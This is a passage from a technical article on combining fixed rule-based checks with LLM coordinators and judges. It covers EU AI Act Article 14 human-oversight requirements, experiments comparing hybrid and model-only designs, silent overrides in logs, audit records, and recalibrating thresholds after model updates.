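The researchers found the delays because they looked for them every month. If they had measured only how often clinicians reordered the drug, the alert would have looked like a success. A team that adds a veto to a model similarly needs to check the refused cases, including whether anyone dealt with them afterwards and how long that took.

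### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This category includes certain uses in areas such as employment, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices.

The people assigned to this task must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

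- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

A fixed check can't meet these requirements alone, because the article assigns all these abilities to "natural persons" (human beings). But it can help a person meet them, because a hold gives a reviewer time to reject an output, and the article allows oversight measures that the provider builds into the system.

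The article doesn't generally require a person to review every decision, but oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. In principle, the article therefore allows selective review if the rule sends people the right cases.

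Automatic override can also be compatible with the article, which concerns the output of the whole system. Code may therefore replace the coordinator's answer as long as a person can still reject the system's final one. But a reviewer who doesn't know that the coordinator disagreed may find it harder to interpret the output correctly, which is another reason to show the conflict.

A veto that no supervisor can lift is harder to reconcile with the article. If the refusal counts as part of the system's output, the person in charge should normally be able to disregard it. A route outside the system, like the phone call to the pharmacy in Philadelphia, could make this possible. The words "appropriate and proportionate" may also allow a few absolute prohibitions.

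Lupascu and Lupascu present ElephantBroker's dashboard and approval queue as support for Article 14. These features let a supervisor refuse an action, but the law requires effective oversight, which a supervisor who approves everything doesn't provide. It remains difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). One practical test would be to plant known errors among the cases, as Anthropic's experiment did, and count how many the reviewers catch.

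Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, changed the timetable. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

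The article applies to high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

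## When a model alone or a rule alone does as well

A fixed check takes few resources to run, but someone has to write it, keep its records and retest it whenever a model changes. That work is worthwhile only if the rule and model together do better than either alone. On the hackathon invoices, the strict union of rules and model easily beat both. On MATH, DarkForest did no better than taking its agents' top answer without a coordinator.

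### Where a model alone kept up

Handschuh and colleagues used the synthetic intake interviews mentioned earlier, which had 4 to 96 questions, to find the point where a model can no longer apply all the rules by itself. In one version, a reasoning model ran the whole interview with every rule in its prompt. In the hybrid version, code chose each question, one model worded it, a judge model decided whether the person had answered it, and code chose the next step.

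With up to 48 questions, the model alone was right in at least 58 of 60 runs and the hybrid in all 60. Sixty runs are too few to distinguish those results, although a model that makes two errors in 60 runs could have a true error rate as high as 11%. The break-even point was 64 questions. At 96, the model alone was right in only 31 of 60 runs, as reported earlier, while the hybrid made no errors in 770 runs. Handschuh and colleagues class 45 of the model's 50 errors at 64 and 96 questions as unsafe.

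Most of the checks described so far have far fewer rules than that. CoSafe has seven and the Duke medical system has 15, so a good reasoning model could perhaps apply them from its prompt, though nothing would force it to.

The break-even point also depends on the model. With its reasoning switched off, the same model decided 10 of 30 interviews correctly on its own and all 30 in the hybrid. Of six local models with up to 70 billion parameters, one with 9 billion was good enough for single decisions in the hybrid, but none was good enough alone. With the discount that providers give for prompt text they have already processed, the two designs cost about the same at 64 and 96 questions.

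The model alone was the better choice for an easy document review. It read five clean documents and made the right decision in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the hybrid, and took a third of the time. The hybrid also supplied a proof and a list of missing evidence.

The hybrid did better when the questions covered many documents at once. With 100 agreements in 376 documents, a model alone still answered questions about single decisions correctly, but at a low reasoning setting it got none of six complete lists exactly right. The hybrid, in which a model extracted the facts and rules built the lists, answered all ten of its questions correctly. Extraction had a one-time cost of 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the hybrid could become cheaper only after about 36 questions.

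These experiments are only indirect evidence about a single check at the end, because rules steered or filtered the models throughout. No version let a model decide freely and then compared its decision with the evidence. In the interviews, such a check would have needed the person's answers as structured facts, and code that had those facts could have made the decision without the model.

### A quotation rule that refused right answers

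One of the filters resembles a final veto more closely than the others, and it made the results worse. A model extracted values from documents and had to support each one with a quotation. Code accepted a value only if the quotation appeared word for word in the document. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 60% alone and 45% under this rule, because the rule rejected correct values.

For example, a lease might say "Nordlicht GmbH, hereinafter the Tenant". If the model correctly names Nordlicht GmbH as the tenant but quotes "the Tenant, Nordlicht GmbH", the code finds no match and discards the right answer. If the model read the documents equally well with and without the rule, the rule discarded about a quarter of the model's correct values.

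The two percentages may slightly understate the rule's value. A veto never supplies an answer, so it can't raise the share of values a system gets right. It can stop wrong values from getting through, but the comparison doesn't show how many it stopped. Handschuh and colleagues conclude that an acceptance rule has to fit the model's ability to quote. An engineer could check the fit before adopting the rule by counting how often the model's quotations fail to match when its values are right.

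### A fixed vote against a coordinator

Sometimes a system can do without the model. Handschuh and colleagues mention a hackathon entry for answering questions about statistics, in which rules alone matched a 70-billion-parameter model on the main test set. Qasim and Zhang (2025) give a more detailed comparison in *MARBLE*, a system that predicts the severity of a traffic accident on a scale from 1 to 4.

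MARBLE has five agents. One is an ordinary statistical model, such as a random forest, that sees all the data about the accident. The other four are small language models that each see one kind of information, such as the weather or the time of day. Each agent gives a severity level and a confidence from 0 to 1. Code then adds up a score for each level *k*:

S(k) = Σ w_a × c_a × β_k

The sum runs over the agents *a* that chose level *k*. The weight w_a is 3.0 for the statistical model and between 1.0 and 1.5 for the others, and c_a is the agent's confidence. The factor β_k is 1.2 for levels 1 and 4, which are rare, and 1 for levels 2 and 3. Here is an invented case:

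| Agent | Level chosen | Weight | Confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 3 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Time | 3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Environment | 4 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 1.26 |
| Location | 4 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Spatial | 2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Level 4 wins by 2.41 to 2.30. Without the factor for rare levels it would have lost, with a score of 2.01.

Another rule can override this vote when the statistical model is very confident. Qasim and Zhang give two thresholds, 0.75 and 0.8, but don't state the full condition. At a confidence of 0.75, the statistical model contributes at least 2.25 to its own level, more than any single language model can. The override therefore matters only when at least two language models agree on a different level. It lets one trusted source overrule an agreement, which is the reverse of DarkForest's check.

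In the alternative version, a small language model reads the five outputs and chooses the level. According to the published equations, the same final step follows either way:

```
if override_condition:                   answer = statistical_model
elif coordinator_confidence > threshold: answer = coordinator
else:                                    compare the two weighted confidences
```

Qasim and Zhang ran two versions, one with a language-model coordinator followed by a fixed check and the other with rules alone. Both used the same four language models and accident records from the UK and the US.

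| Language model | Coordinator, then check (UK / US) | Rules alone (UK / US) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 65.8% / 67.5% | 79.5% / 81.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 69.2% / 70.9% | 83.1% / 84.8% |
| Mistral 1.3B | 71.5% / 72.8% | 86.8% / 87.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 72.1% / 73.4% | 87.2% / 87.6% |

The fixed rule alone was about 14 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the coordinator every time. Qasim and Zhang also report a gap of up to 23.7 points, but that compares different models. Their best results, 89.5% accuracy for the UK and 89.8% for the US, come from a fine-tuned model that they tested only with the fixed rule. The coordinator's accuracy was lowest, at 60%, when fatal accidents were rare in the test data, while the fixed rule's stayed above 87%.

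The rule removes the coordinator's call, one of the five language-model calls per accident. Qasim and Zhang describe the rule as more efficient only in general terms and give no prices or response times for either version.

MARBLE's reported accuracy is surprisingly high. On the UK data, a gradient-boosting model alone scored 42.8%, and the best prompting method with LLaMA 3.2 3B scored 30.5%. If MARBLE's five agents were only that good and made independent mistakes, at least one of them would be right about 87% of the time. The vote can return only a level that some agent chose, so to reach the reported 87.2% it would have to pick a correct agent almost every time there was one. The agents may be much better than those baselines, because each handles only a few fields, but Qasim and Zhang don't report their individual scores.

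Removing the environment agent cut US accuracy to 22.5%, far below that of statistical models alone. This result is harder to explain, because the statistical model still had the largest weight. The comparison suggests that a coordinator with 1 to 3 billion parameters is a poor replacement for a tuned vote, but the size of the gap is doubtful.

### A coordinator against a plain vote

A better coordinator that is given more to read can reverse the result. In *ORCH*, Zhou and Chan (2026) had three commercial models each write an analysis of about 500 words on part of a question. One of the three, usually the first on the system's list, then read all the analyses and chose the answer. They call the design deterministic because the steps and settings are fixed, but a model still makes the decision. The table compares this design with a majority vote among the same three models on 300 questions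 per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Merging model | Seconds per question (vote / merging model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.0% | 81.3% | 3.0 / 11.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.7% | 73.3% | 3.0 / 18.3 |
| GSM8K | 39.7% | 94.0% | 3.0 / 11.5 |

The merging version cost about three times as much as the vote. Much of its gain may come from letting the models reason in text rather than from the merging model, since the voters returned only an answer, with no analysis. On GSM8K, whose problems need several steps, the single models took between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, so they probably didn't write out their working.

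Zhou and Chan could have made a fairer comparison on the multiple-choice questions. They told each agent to end its analysis with a provisional letter, and code could have counted those letters. Their majority vote used separate one-letter replies instead.

Neither study settles whether a model or a rule should combine the answers in other systems, but a team can test this on its own. If it stores the agents' answers, the coordinator's original answer and the final answer, it can score the vote, the coordinator and the two together from a single run on cases with known answers. It can't make this comparison if the code has overwritten the coordinator's original answer.

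### Corrections that nobody can see

Some systems do overwrite the model's decision. Handschuh and colleagues found a "Silent Rule Override" in a comparison system. Besides the changes described earlier, the system's code turned a judge model's "yes" into "no" when a text pattern marked the person's answer as vague.

Recording an unreachable judge as "yes" does the most damage, because the failure then looks like an approval. If a judge approves 60% of the cases it evaluates and is unreachable for 5% of all cases, the log shows a 62% approval rate. That rate wouldn't seem odd, yet the judge never evaluated about one in twelve of the approved cases. An engineer who used the log to decide whether the judge was too lenient would be counting outages along with the judge's decisions.

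Silent corrections also make it impossible to count how often the code fixes a verdict and how often it breaks one. If the log contains only the corrected verdict, the code's fixes look like correct answers from the model, and the code's errors look like the model's errors. A team might therefore keep a poor model or replace a good one.

The remedy is to record the model's reply first and make the correction in a separate, visible rule. A useful record holds the original decision, the rule that fired and the evidence it used. For the fire certificate in the first example, it could look like this:

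```
original:  180   (coordinator, model version 3)
evidence:  120, 120, 180
rule:      restore majority, version 2, needs 2 of 3
final:     120
```

If the coordinator had been unreachable, the first line would read "no reply". Handschuh and colleagues want a system to distinguish four outcomes: a failed call, a reply in the wrong format, a judge's "unclear", and a question that the rules can't settle. They also warn about "decorative" checks, the reverse of silent ones. When a decorative check fails, the log shows the failure, but no rule acts on it and the decision goes through.

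Several log designs also protect records against later changes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes one sealed record per decision. Each record lists the policy clauses behind the decision and whether each part of the system carried it out, since an override triggered in one component may never reach the component that sends the payment. Both this design and the one in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) leave old records unedited and add each correction as a new entry that points to the original. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) would also link technical changes to the people who approved them, which for a fixed check would include whoever set the threshold.

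Good records can be more useful than the check itself. In a test of telephone triage with simulated callers, a model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs, while Handschuh and colleagues' hybrid was right in only 243. The recorded verdicts and reasons showed that the hybrid's errors had a single cause, which the researchers corrected in one place in the judge. The hybrid was then right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers. This matched the model alone, at a lower cost per call.

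### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold that suits one model may not suit the next. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026), small models score each pause in a conversation, and an assistant offers a hint if the score is high enough. The best threshold was 0.60 for a Llama model with about a billion parameters and 0.24 for a Gemma model of similar size. Keeping the 0.60 threshold after a switch to Gemma would result in fewer hints than intended.

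Updating a judge model within the same family can change which proposals a fixed rule selects. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of three judge models the same research proposals and instructions. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selection changed when a fixed rule took the top 30%. The new Mistral model still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone reading only the explanations would not have noticed the problem.

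The right repair depends on what has changed:

- If all the scores have moved up or down together, a new threshold is enough.
- If the proposals have changed places, no new threshold can restore the old order, and the team has to score the old cases again with the new judge.
- If nearly all the scores are the same, the team should not use the new judge for that task.

Zhang and Yang found that about 200 calls on a fixed set of test cases are enough to distinguish these situations before the new judge scores anything important. The test cases have to resemble the real work, because the same Mistral update that failed on research proposals could still distinguish good code from bad.

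Resetting a threshold takes little work when the aim is to keep false alarms at a chosen rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. After the language model is updated, the engineer runs 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new version and picks the threshold that again flags, say, 1% of them. This needs no new labels, because the prompts are already known to be harmless. The engineer does need the prompts themselves, not just their old scores. Potential attackers should not be able to add prompts to the set.

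The reset restores the false-alarm rate but not the share of harmful prompts that the classifier catches. Choosing a looser target doesn't always remove the need for a reset. Of the 11 set-ups whose false-alarm rate left the acceptable range at a target of 1%, six also left it at 5%.

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing the whole system by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases and measuring how often the outcome changes, for example from "answer" to "escalate". A change may be an improvement, so the team can use this comparison only to find cases to inspect. The comparison doesn't detect a wrong answer that replaces a right one, because both count as "answer", so the team still has to retest the override on cases with known answers.

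Thresholds can also go out of date when the cases change. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that a decision model called Jev, calibrated in English, had the promised reliability in only 8 of 51 language settings. A company that expands into a new country may therefore need to recalibrate a check even if its code and models have not changed.
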